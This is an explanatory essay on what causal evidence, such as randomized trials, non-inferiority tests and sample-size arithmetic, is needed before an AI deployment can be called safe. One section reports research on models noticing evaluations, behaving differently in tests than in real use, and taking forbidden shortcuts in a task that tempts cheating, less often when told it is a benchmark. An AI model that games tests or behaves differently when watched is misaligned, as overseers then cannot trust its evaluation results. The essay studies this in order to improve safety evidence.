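# What causal evidence should be required before an AI deployment is called safe

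## What it means to say that an AI deployment is safe

An AI deployment is an AI system in use among people, such as a chatbot on their phones, a program that flags hospital patients for a nurse, or software that advises a judge on bail. Developers, regulators and buyers often call such deployments safe. This is a causal claim, because it implies that people are no worse off, or only slightly worse off, than they would have been without the system or with the version it replaced. Such claims belong to causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates the effects of something from what merely happens alongside it. Medical researchers have spent decades refining its best-known tool, the randomized trial. AI developers rely more on tests of a model's outputs before release, which don't measure how the deployment affects people.

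### Five blanks to fill in

Nobody can check whether an AI deployment is safe until the company deploying it names the harm, the population, the comparator (what the deployment is being compared with), the period, and the largest increase in the harm that it would tolerate. For example, a company has an update ready for its general-purpose chatbot. The new version is warmer and keeps conversations going for longer, and someone at the company worries that it may change how often users fall into severe distress. (The example and its numbers are invented.) A testable safety claim might be that, over the 30 days after the switch, the update raises the share of adult users who fall into severe distress by no more than 1 in 10,000, compared with leaving them on the old version.

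Whether an update counts as safe can depend on how the blanks are filled in. "Severe distress" has to be something researchers can count, such as scores above a fixed cut-off on a clinical questionnaire or visits to emergency care, and an update could lower one count while raising the other. The period matters because a warmer chatbot might comfort people in the first week but leave them more isolated after six months. The population matters because an average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of users have a history of psychosis, and the update raises their risk by 100 in 10,000 without affecting anyone else. The increase across all users is then 1 in 10,000, just within the tolerance, so the claim holds for adults in general. It fails for people with a history of psychosis, whose increase in risk is a hundred times the tolerance.

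No finite study can show that an increase in harm is exactly zero, so a company that declines to state a tolerance still has an undisclosed one. Stating the tolerance (statisticians call it a non-inferiority margin when they fix it before seeing the data) looks callous because it seems to permit some harm, but it also lets readers work out how many people could be affected. A seemingly tiny increase of one in 10,000 would affect a thousand people among ten million users.

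The comparator is perhaps the easiest part of a safety claim to leave out. Suppose that, of the same 10,000 people, 12 would experience severe distress over 30 days if they used the update, 10 if they used the old version, 15 if they had no chatbot, and 8 if they had a text line staffed by trained counsellors. The update adds 2 cases compared with the old version and 4 compared with the counsellors, but prevents 3 compared with no chatbot. With a tolerance of 1 extra case per 10,000, the company could truthfully call the update safe compared with no chatbot, but not compared with the old version or the counsellors. The right comparator depends on who is deciding what. It is the old version for an engineer deciding whether to approve the release, no chatbot for a parent deciding whether a teenager should have the app at all, and the counsellors for a health service that wants to replace its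 text line.

"No chatbot" also needs to be defined, because people without one do something else instead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for software that institutions use to make or guide decisions about people. It borrows Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organization would do without a predictive model, which is usually to apply manual rules and let staff use their discretion. The alternative to bail software is a judge's own judgment, including any biases. In housing, Johnson and Zhang found that the priority categories for vouchers reflected a loose mix of values, from old ideas about who deserves help to local ties and health needs. The alternative to the chatbot might be a search engine, a friend, or a competitor's chatbot. If most users would switch to the competitor's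 chatbot, then a comparison with no chatbot at all assumes a situation that would not occur.

A company can reasonably weigh the benefits, the costs and the ease of reversing course, and decide to release a system before it knows the effect on distress. But to call the release safe is to make a claim about that effect, and good reasons for releasing the system don't make that claim true.

### What would have happened otherwise

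Statisticians make the phrase "than they would have been" precise with potential outcomes. Each person has one potential outcome for each option, which is what would happen to them under that option, whether or not they end up with it. The table below lists both potential outcomes for five invented users, where 1 means severe distress within 30 days and 0 means none. The company made the update optional, and two of the five users took it.

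| User | Outcome on old version | Outcome on update | Effect of update | Version chosen | Outcome observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | update | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | −1 | old | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | +1 | old | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | +1 | update | 1 |
| Ema | 1 | 1 | 0 | old | 1 |

The update would spare Ben and harm Chloe and Dev. No researcher could fill in this table from data, because Ana cannot spend the same 30 days on both versions. Researchers can observe only the last two columns. Since they generally cannot measure individual effects, they try to estimate the average effect, which is the mean of the fourth column: (0 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = +0.2. If everyone had the update, 3 of the 5 would fall into distress (60%), and if everyone had the old version, 2 would (40%). The gap of 20 percentage points, called the risk difference, equals the average effect. An average can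 hide people like Ben, whom the update helps, and in another table it could hide people whom an update harms.

An estimand is the causal quantity that a study aims to estimate. Specifying one means stating the population, the options compared, the outcome, the period and the effect measure. Here, the estimand is the difference in 30-day risk of severe distress between giving all five users the update and giving all five the old version. To call a deployment safe is to claim that the estimand does not exceed some limit. The effect measure must be specified because the same result can sound different in another measure. For example, an increase from 10 to 12 cases per 10,000 is a risk difference of 2 per 10,000 and also a 20% increase.

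Now see what the company would find if it just compared the users who took the update with the users who did not. Of the two who took it, one fell into distress (50%). Of the three who stayed put, two did (67%). The update seems to lower the risk by 17 points, when in truth it raises it by 20. The arithmetic behind the error is worth following:

observed difference = effect on those who took the update + gap between the groups on the old version

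−17 = +50 − 67

The update harms Ana and Dev by 50 points on average. But neither of them would have fallen into distress on the old version, while two of the three users who kept it did. The two groups differed before the update, perhaps because people who are already struggling ignore prompts to install things. Mixing the update's effect with such existing differences is called confounding. More data does not remove it, because five million users who chose in the same pattern would give the same wrong answer, only more precisely.

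Randomization removes this bias by letting chance, rather than the users, decide who gets the update. There are ten ways to pick two of these five people for the update. The resulting estimates range from −33 to +67 points, and their average is exactly +20. A single draw among five people can therefore mislead badly, but the estimates are not systematically too high or too low, and with thousands of people the spread from luck shrinks.

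A confidence interval shows how much of that spread remains. Suppose the company randomizes 200,000 users, half to each version, and counts 120 cases of severe distress on the update and 100 on the old version. The estimated risk difference is 2 per 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to +4.9 per 10,000. (Across repeated studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.) Because the data are compatible with both a small benefit and an increase nearly five times the company's tolerance, they do not show that the update is harmful and fall well short of showing that it is safe.

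In a randomized experiment with real users, some people assigned to the update will never open the app that month. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned a version, whether or not the person uses it. Researchers favour this measure because it keeps the randomized groups intact. Excluding people who never opened the app would reintroduce confounding, because users choose whether to open it. But including them dilutes the measured effect. If only half of the assigned users open the app, and the update harms 4 in 10,000 of those who do, the intention-to-treat effect is 2 in 10,000. That is half the figure needed by a company whose tolerance for harm concerns active users.

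A causal estimate can lack internal validity or external validity. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how access to AI changes what people can do, and it groups the difficulties partly by these two kinds of validity. Internal validity is the extent to which the assumptions behind a causal estimate hold within the study. It is lower if, for example, people in the comparison group get access to the new system through friends. External validity is the extent to which the effect carries over to other people, settings and outcomes. A flawless experiment on adult volunteers in one country has high internal validity but may reveal little about teenagers in another. The paper also raises a concern that applies to the table above, whose columns are well defined only if "the update" is one stable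 thing and "without it" describes a definite alternative. Both conditions are harder to meet with AI because developers keep changing their models and AI tools have spread through everyday work.

### Why model tests leave the question open

Most of the evidence released with an AI system comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Paskov and colleagues write that the evaluation methods behind AI governance largely compare AI systems with one another and often don't adequately measure how those systems affect users. In the table's terms, a benchmark score includes no users, no outcomes for them, and no comparator under which those outcomes might have differed. How a model's answer affects a user's state of mind depends on what the user typed, which part of the answer she read, whether she believed it, and what she did next.

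Even claims about a model alone often go beyond what the test supports. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions of which PhD-level experts answer about 65% correctly. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives little support to the claim that it can reason in general. Calling a deployment safe requires an even larger inference, from how the model answers questions to what happens to the people who use it.

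*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) makes the same complaint about safety metrics. An "11% hallucination rate" (the share of outputs with made-up content) doesn't specify which outputs were counted, for which users or under which conditions. A filter that looks for the word "self-harm" treats a public health campaign the same way as a person in crisis, and it can miss harmful content that avoids the word. Schwartz and Waters are promoting their own testing forum, so they have an interest in finding fault with existing tests. Still, the filter example applies to the chatbot update, because the new version could score better on such a filter even as more of its users become distressed.

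Liu and colleagues collect cases of both disappointing and successful deployments. In one large pilot, researchers randomized which caseworkers had access to a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. At Georgia State University, a data-driven advising scheme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. No one could have foreseen these results from the accuracy of the predictions alone, because they also depended on what people did with the predictions.

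### Medical advice, with and without people

The clearest demonstration of the gap is a randomized trial that tested the same language models alone and when used by members of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them short medical scenarios from a set of ten, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Participants said what they would do, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

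Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Comparing the models with people's ordinary habits is more realistic than comparing them with no help at all.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

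The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when tested alone. One reason is that the models tested alone had received the full scenario, while participants decided for themselves what to pass on. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. Participants also often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were correct only slightly more often. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

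Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 matching questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. Models sometimes scored above 80% on these questions when people using the same model scored below 20%. The researchers also had a language model play the patient, a common substitute for human testers. The simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions bore no relation to real people's, and their success at choosing a course of action was only weakly related.

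The trial's internal validity is good. Participants with a chatbot had to consult it at least once per scenario, so assignment and use nearly coincided, and dropout rates were similar across groups. The researchers did replace 98 people after the models failed to respond in time, so the estimates describe working chatbots, whereas a live service also has outages. External validity is weaker. The participants were paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms, and the trial measured correct answers on a form rather than health. The models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best available. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but left open whether real users would benefit. A model that asked better questions might recover much of the information participants left out, so the gap in 2024 is a poor guide to the gap today. The failure of benchmarks and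 simulated users to predict that gap is harder to dismiss, because developers still use both to decide whether a system is ready.

### When the model notices the test

Tests before release have a further problem that trials of pills do not, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents results from the institute's pre-release testing of models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on that work, in 96% of runs of one such test Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its score describes its behavior in tests, and inferring its behavior with users is another problem of external validity.

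A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a study at OpenAI of how agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with some independence, respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models studied handled such moments less well in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, which is the opposite of the common fear that models behave better when they think someone is checking. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's objective shifted success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions.

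A smaller experiment fits better with the fear that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may not conflict with what Hsu and Arnesen found, because the added line both announced a test and hinted at what it was measuring.

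## How much data it takes to rule out harm

Researchers often report that a new system made "no significant difference" to some harm. This means the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so chance alone could explain the gap between the groups. This result can occur because the system is harmless or because the study had too few participants to detect the harm.

In the chatbot update example, the tolerance is 1 extra case of severe distress per 10,000 users over 30 days. Two hypothetical research teams randomly assign users to the old version or the update, and both estimate an increase of 0.2 cases per 10,000.

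| Study | Users per version | Cases, old version | Cases, update | Increase per 10,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100,000 | 100 | 102 | 0.2 | −2.6 to +3.0 |
| Large | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,040 | 0.2 | −0.4 to +0.8 |

Neither team finds a significant difference, but the small study can't rule out an increase of three times the tolerance, while the large one rules out any increase above 0.8. If a third team got the same estimate from 30 million users per version, its interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.36. The update would then be significantly worse than the old version and still within the tolerance, so a test for significance can't replace a check against the tolerance.

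In May 2026, as part of its work on risks that become clear only over time, OpenAI reported "no meaningful user preference" between ChatGPT responses with and without safety summaries in everyday chats. How informative that result is depends on how small a preference the test could have detected.

### The non-inferiority test

An ordinary significance test assumes that the old and updated versions are equally safe unless the data give strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. A small study therefore helps a company that wants to find no harm. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the update is unacceptably worse, and a small study usually provides too little evidence to reject that.

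The company first sets the margin, here 1 extra case per 10,000, and writes it down before anyone sees the data. It then runs the experiment, computes the 95% confidence interval for the increase in risk, and compares the upper end with the margin. If the upper end is below the margin, the update passes. If the whole interval is above the margin, the experiment has shown unacceptable harm. If the interval contains the margin, the result is inconclusive, and the company cannot yet claim the update is safe. The large study in the table passes and the small one is inconclusive. An update whose true increase in risk exactly equaled the margin would pass only about 2.5% of the time.

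If the company's records miss most cases of distress, or many people assigned to the update never open the app, the two groups will look more alike than they should. Sloppy work is therefore more dangerous here than in a trial meant to show a benefit, because it helps the company show that its update is harmless. The company should report the effect on people who actually used the update alongside the intention-to-treat effect.

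The amount of data needed depends on the margin, which is how much worse than the existing option a new one is allowed to be. In drug trials, researchers often derive the margin from earlier trials of the standard treatment against a placebo. If an old antibiotic cures 20 percentage points more patients than a placebo, they might let a new one cure up to 10 points fewer than the old one, so that it keeps at least half of the benefit. Few AI products have a history of such trials, so their developers have to justify the margin by how many people it would allow to be harmed, how badly, and what users get in return.

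A company can abuse the test by choosing the margin after seeing the interval or by picking an unsafe comparator. Harm can also accumulate when each release is compared only with the previous one. If ten successive updates each added 0.5 cases per 10,000, each could pass against a margin of 1, but together they would add 5 cases to the original 10. Drug researchers call this biocreep, and it is a particular worry for AI because developers release new versions so often. Testing each release against a fixed older version as well as the latest one would reveal the accumulated increase.

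### When nothing goes wrong

Small studies of rare harms often record no cases. In a 1983 paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand showed how to calculate the highest risk consistent with such a result. Suppose 1,000 people use a new chatbot for a month and none comes to serious harm. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a risk that high is hard to believe. If the true risk were 0.3%, the chance would be about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, 0.3% is therefore the highest risk that the study leaves open.

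The general rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the risk p. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hence the name "rule of three": no events among n people leaves a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. (This bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/n.)

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged the rule of three on their fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, from keyhole surgery, which was then booming. The rule is even more sobering for software because so many people use it. Finding no cases among 1,000 people is consistent with anything from zero to 300,000 cases among 100 million users. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a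 median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Those studies mostly measured how well people performed with AI, which takes far fewer participants than detecting a rare harm. If a study with 110 participants had looked for a rare harm and found none, the upper bound on the harm's rate would have been 2.7%.

Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic to guide decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in further calculations, and that it is better to use everything already known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. For example, if a study of 1,000 people looked for ten kinds of harm and found none, adding the ten separate bounds gives 3%, although the same data limit the risk of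 at least one of these harms to 0.3%.

These are good objections to treating 3/n as an estimate of the risk, but they give less support to a safety claim that rests on a clean record. A small change to a chatbot that millions of people have used without trouble deserves more initial trust than a new product. But the claim then rests mostly on the earlier record, so the company should present that record and explain why it still applies.

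### How many people a study needs

The number of people needed to rule out a given increase follows from the width of the confidence interval. Let p be the usual risk of the harm, n the number of people in each group and d the margin. The estimated difference between the groups has a standard error (its typical error from luck) of √(2p(1 − p)/n), and the upper end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. Suppose the update truly makes no difference, and the company wants an 80% chance of showing that. The margin then has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

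n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

(The exact multiplier is 15.7.) An ordinary test needs the same number of people for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of d.

For the chatbot update, with a usual risk of 10 per 10,000 and a margin of 1 per 10,000, the formula gives 1.6 million people per version. Because the formula squares the margin, d, halving it quadruples the number of people needed. A company can also abuse the formula by starting with the number of users it can study and adopting whatever margin results. With 10,000 users per version, that margin is about 13 extra cases per 10,000, which would more than double the risk.

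When the margin is a relative increase, each group needs about the same number of cases of harm, however rare the harm is. For a 10% increase, d is 0.1p, and the formula reduces to roughly 1,600/p people per group, about 1,600 of whom would suffer the harm. A rarer harm therefore requires larger groups.

| Outcome | Usual risk | People per group for a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent in a chat | 0.15% a week | 1.1 million |
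| Possible signs of psychosis or mania in a chat | 0.07% a week | 2.3 million |
| Death by suicide | 14 per 100,000 a year | 11 million |

The first two rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations show such signs. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported 800 million weekly users that October, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. An experiment with a million people in each group would have included only one in 400 weekly users. A company of that size could easily run an experiment large enough to detect a 10% rise in such conversations.

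Measuring harm is harder than recruiting enough people. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the figures significantly, and that a system for finding rare conversations must allow some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. False alarms also make an increase in harm harder to detect. Suppose half of the flagged conversations are false alarms and an update raises the number of real cases by 10%. The flagged total then rises by only 5%, and the company needs about 4.3 million people per group to detect the increase.

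Even the largest companies would struggle to run an experiment big enough to detect a 10% rise in suicides. The age-adjusted US suicide rate was 14.1 per 100,000 in 2023 (Garnett and Zehner, 2025, *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*) and 13.7 in 2024 (KFF, *Suicide Deaths*). If users die by suicide at a similar rate, the company would have to keep 11 million people on each version for a year and then match them to death records. A 30-day experiment would need about 140 million people on each version. Among 100 million users, a 10% rise would mean about 1,400 more deaths a year, compared with 48,789 suicides in the whole country in 2025 (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026, *Mortality in the United States*).

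A study can be smaller if it measures a more common outcome. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cites an estimated 2.9 million Americans aged 12 and over who reported having attempted suicide in 2024, about 60 times the number who died by suicide. A study of attempts might need around 200,000 people per group for a year. It would have to ask participants whether they had attempted suicide, and those in the worst state may be the least likely to answer. All these sample sizes also assume that the company analyses the data once, at the planned end, because repeated analyses raise the chance of a false result.

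*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) accepts that live experiments struggle with rare outcomes and recommends combining them with other evidence. The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Netflix, disagrees about whether simulated users can ever replace real ones, because simulation is most attractive where real data are scarce or risky to collect, and errors there can have serious consequences. They also write that rare but damaging failures might be enough to block a launch even when average quality improves. A company that relies on live experiments to apply that rule needs experiments large enough to reveal such failures.

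### The same arithmetic for driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind, in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as one "person" in the rule of three, a fleet needs 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million), or 275 million miles without a death, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

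That is the best case, with no deaths at all. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars that are truly 20% safer than human drivers would have to go for an 80% chance of proving that they are safer. Their formula has the same shape as the one for people:

miles ≈ 6.2 × (death rate of the cars)/(difference from human drivers)²

The multiplier is 6.2 instead of 16 because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as exactly known, which removes the need for a second group, and because they test in only one direction. Their test requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Showing that cars are only 5% safer would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test that counts injuries instead requires 161 million miles rather than 11 billion.

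A more lenient test requires less driving. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test for cars that people expect to be safer but would accept if they were slightly worse. If the cars are truly 20% safer and the test allows them to be up to 10% more dangerous, the formula gives about 5 billion miles, less than half as many as the stricter test requires.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar models rely on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, because the cars would have about 99 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to work. It matters much more for very safe cars. For cars that are 80% safer, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is clearly too low, because even a perfect record would require 275 million.

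*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, raises a different objection. It argues that nobody builds a car without many precautions, so the useful question is how much confidence driving adds to what engineers already have. Counting that prior confidence is more realistic than starting from total ignorance, and it can reduce the miles required. The post also defends the simple calculation as a check on overconfidence, since people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence. Companies now have crash records from driverless cars in everyday service, but a larger fleet only covers the required miles sooner and doesn't reduce them.

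### A null result in the laboratory

In AI safety, finding no effect can be good news. Many researchers worry that chatbots could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous content) switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

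Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI didn't triple the success rate, but almost none that it didn't double it. That is enough to reassure someone who would be alarmed only if AI tripled the number of capable amateurs, but not someone who would be alarmed by a 50% increase.

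The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of 2.1. Their final interval still includes that ratio, although the data do rule out an increase of 22 percentage points. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the formula above, ruling out a doubling of the success rate would take about 230 people per group, and ruling out a 50% relative increase would take about 900. Each person would need laboratory space for eight weeks.

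Other results in the same trial suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference is significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but attendance was partly their own choice, so that comparison is more open to bias. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it makes "AI did not help" a poor summary of the trial. Today's models are also much stronger, and Hong and colleagues warn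 against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Harm in a small group

Harm concentrated in one group can be detected with fewer people than harm spread across all users, provided that the company analyzes that group separately. In the earlier example, the update added 100 cases of severe distress per 10,000 people with a history of psychosis, but only 1 per 10,000 across all users. Detecting the increase across all users takes about 1.6 million people per version. If the company knows who has a history of psychosis, and 200 per 10,000 of them fall into severe distress on the old version, it could detect the increase in that group with about 3,100 of them per version.

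To show that harm among people with a history of psychosis increases by less than 1 in 10,000, the tolerance for users in general, the company would need about 31 million of them per version. If 1% of 800 million users had such a history, there would be only 8 million in total. Ruling out a 10% relative increase is more feasible, at about 78,000 people per version. A company that promises to protect small groups therefore has to state a margin for each one, because the margin for the whole population will often be impossible to check in a small group.

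With rarer outcomes, a study runs out of people to enroll even sooner. Garnett and Zehner report that the suicide rate in 2023 among people aged 75 and over was 40.7 per 100,000 for men and 5.1 for women. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 4 million men or 31 million women of that age in each study group. The death counts and rates in Ahmad and colleagues imply that only about 28 million Americans are that old, men and women combined.

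Showing that an effect differs between groups takes even more data. If a study splits its participants into two equal halves, each half's estimate has twice the variance (the square of the standard error) of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two halves has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the effect itself, or about 100 times as many if one group is only 1% of the sample. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped some participants more than others in the cell culture task, for instance those with more experience of biology or chatbots, and found no significant differences. But their sample of 153 people was barely large enough to detect the overall effect, so this is very weak evidence that everyone benefited equally.

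Testing many groups separately can produce misleading results. If an update has no effect on anyone and a company tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. If the update must instead pass a non-inferiority test in every group, a harmless one can fail by chance. With an 80% chance of passing in each group, it would pass in all 20 only about 1% of the time. Raising the chance of passing in all 20 to 80% would take 2.3 times as many people in each group. The company can keep the trial smaller by naming a few groups in advance, based on clinical knowledge or past complaints, and recruiting extra people from those. It also has to know who belongs to those groups, and many users will never have told a chatbot company about their psychiatric history.

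## Randomized trials with recruited users

Researchers outside AI companies cannot assign different versions of a live chatbot to its users, so they recruit and pay volunteers, usually a few hundred or a few thousand. These samples are too small to detect rare harms, but researchers can ask volunteers about their friendships, sleep and mood, which usage logs don't record.

An outside researcher can randomize how a chatbot behaves, who gets one, or who has to stop using one. This choice determines what the trial compares and which people its results describe.

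| What chance decides | Comparator | Whose effect the trial measures |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the chatbot | The same chatbot without the feature | People who use a chatbot either way |
| Access to the chatbot | Whatever people do without it | People who are not yet using it |
| Abstention from AI | Carrying on as usual | Existing users who are willing to stop |

A trial that takes a chatbot away from regular users can give a different answer from one that gives the same chatbot to newcomers. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for two years may have lost the habit of asking colleagues for help. Taking it away for two weeks won't return her to how she would have been had she never used it, and giving it to a newcomer for two weeks won't reproduce the effects of her two years of use.

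### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Trials of a feature are useful to a developer who is choosing between designs. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to affirm whatever its user believes, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They ran five studies with 3,075 people in total, including a three-week study whose sample matched the US census. By the end of that study, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Yet when participants could choose among response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, so a developer who looked only at preferences would have picked the version that reduced satisfaction with those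 interactions.

Researchers can also randomize the strength of a feature. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user over 20 daily sessions, using a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Positive multipliers made the chatbot seek closeness, negative ones made it keep its distance, and multipliers further from zero made either tendency stronger. Because the researchers randomly assigned the multiplier, they could draw a dose-response curve that wasn't biased by lonelier people choosing the warmer chatbot.

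The largest single trial of personal advice comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 UK residents one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while about one in nine talked about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. Right after the conversation, their well-being was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's on a score combining ten questionnaires (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). By the follow-up, it was 0.02 lower (0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

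A single advice session did no lasting average harm compared with a chat about hobbies. But the hobby group also talked to GPT-4o, so if talking to the model at all left people slightly worse off, the harm would appear in both groups and cancel out in the comparison.

Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether some participants got worse in ways the average would not show. In each condition, about 6% to 8% of participants crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or worsened by a meaningful amount, and the rates were very similar across conditions. But the hobby group had only about 250 people, so even if the rates had been identical, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would have extended about 3.4 percentage points in each direction. The trial therefore does not rule out an increase of up to half the usual rate.

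The researchers also tested a safer system than the one the public was using. A second model screened every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. After reviewing the flagged replies by hand, the researchers judged that 0.09% of all messages might have contained harmful advice, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one such message without the filter. The researchers were right to protect the volunteers, but as a result the trial provides little evidence about the effects of GPT-4o's worst advice.

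### When people choose their own dose

A widely reported 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant overall effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But the headlines focused on the participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day, who ended up worse off.

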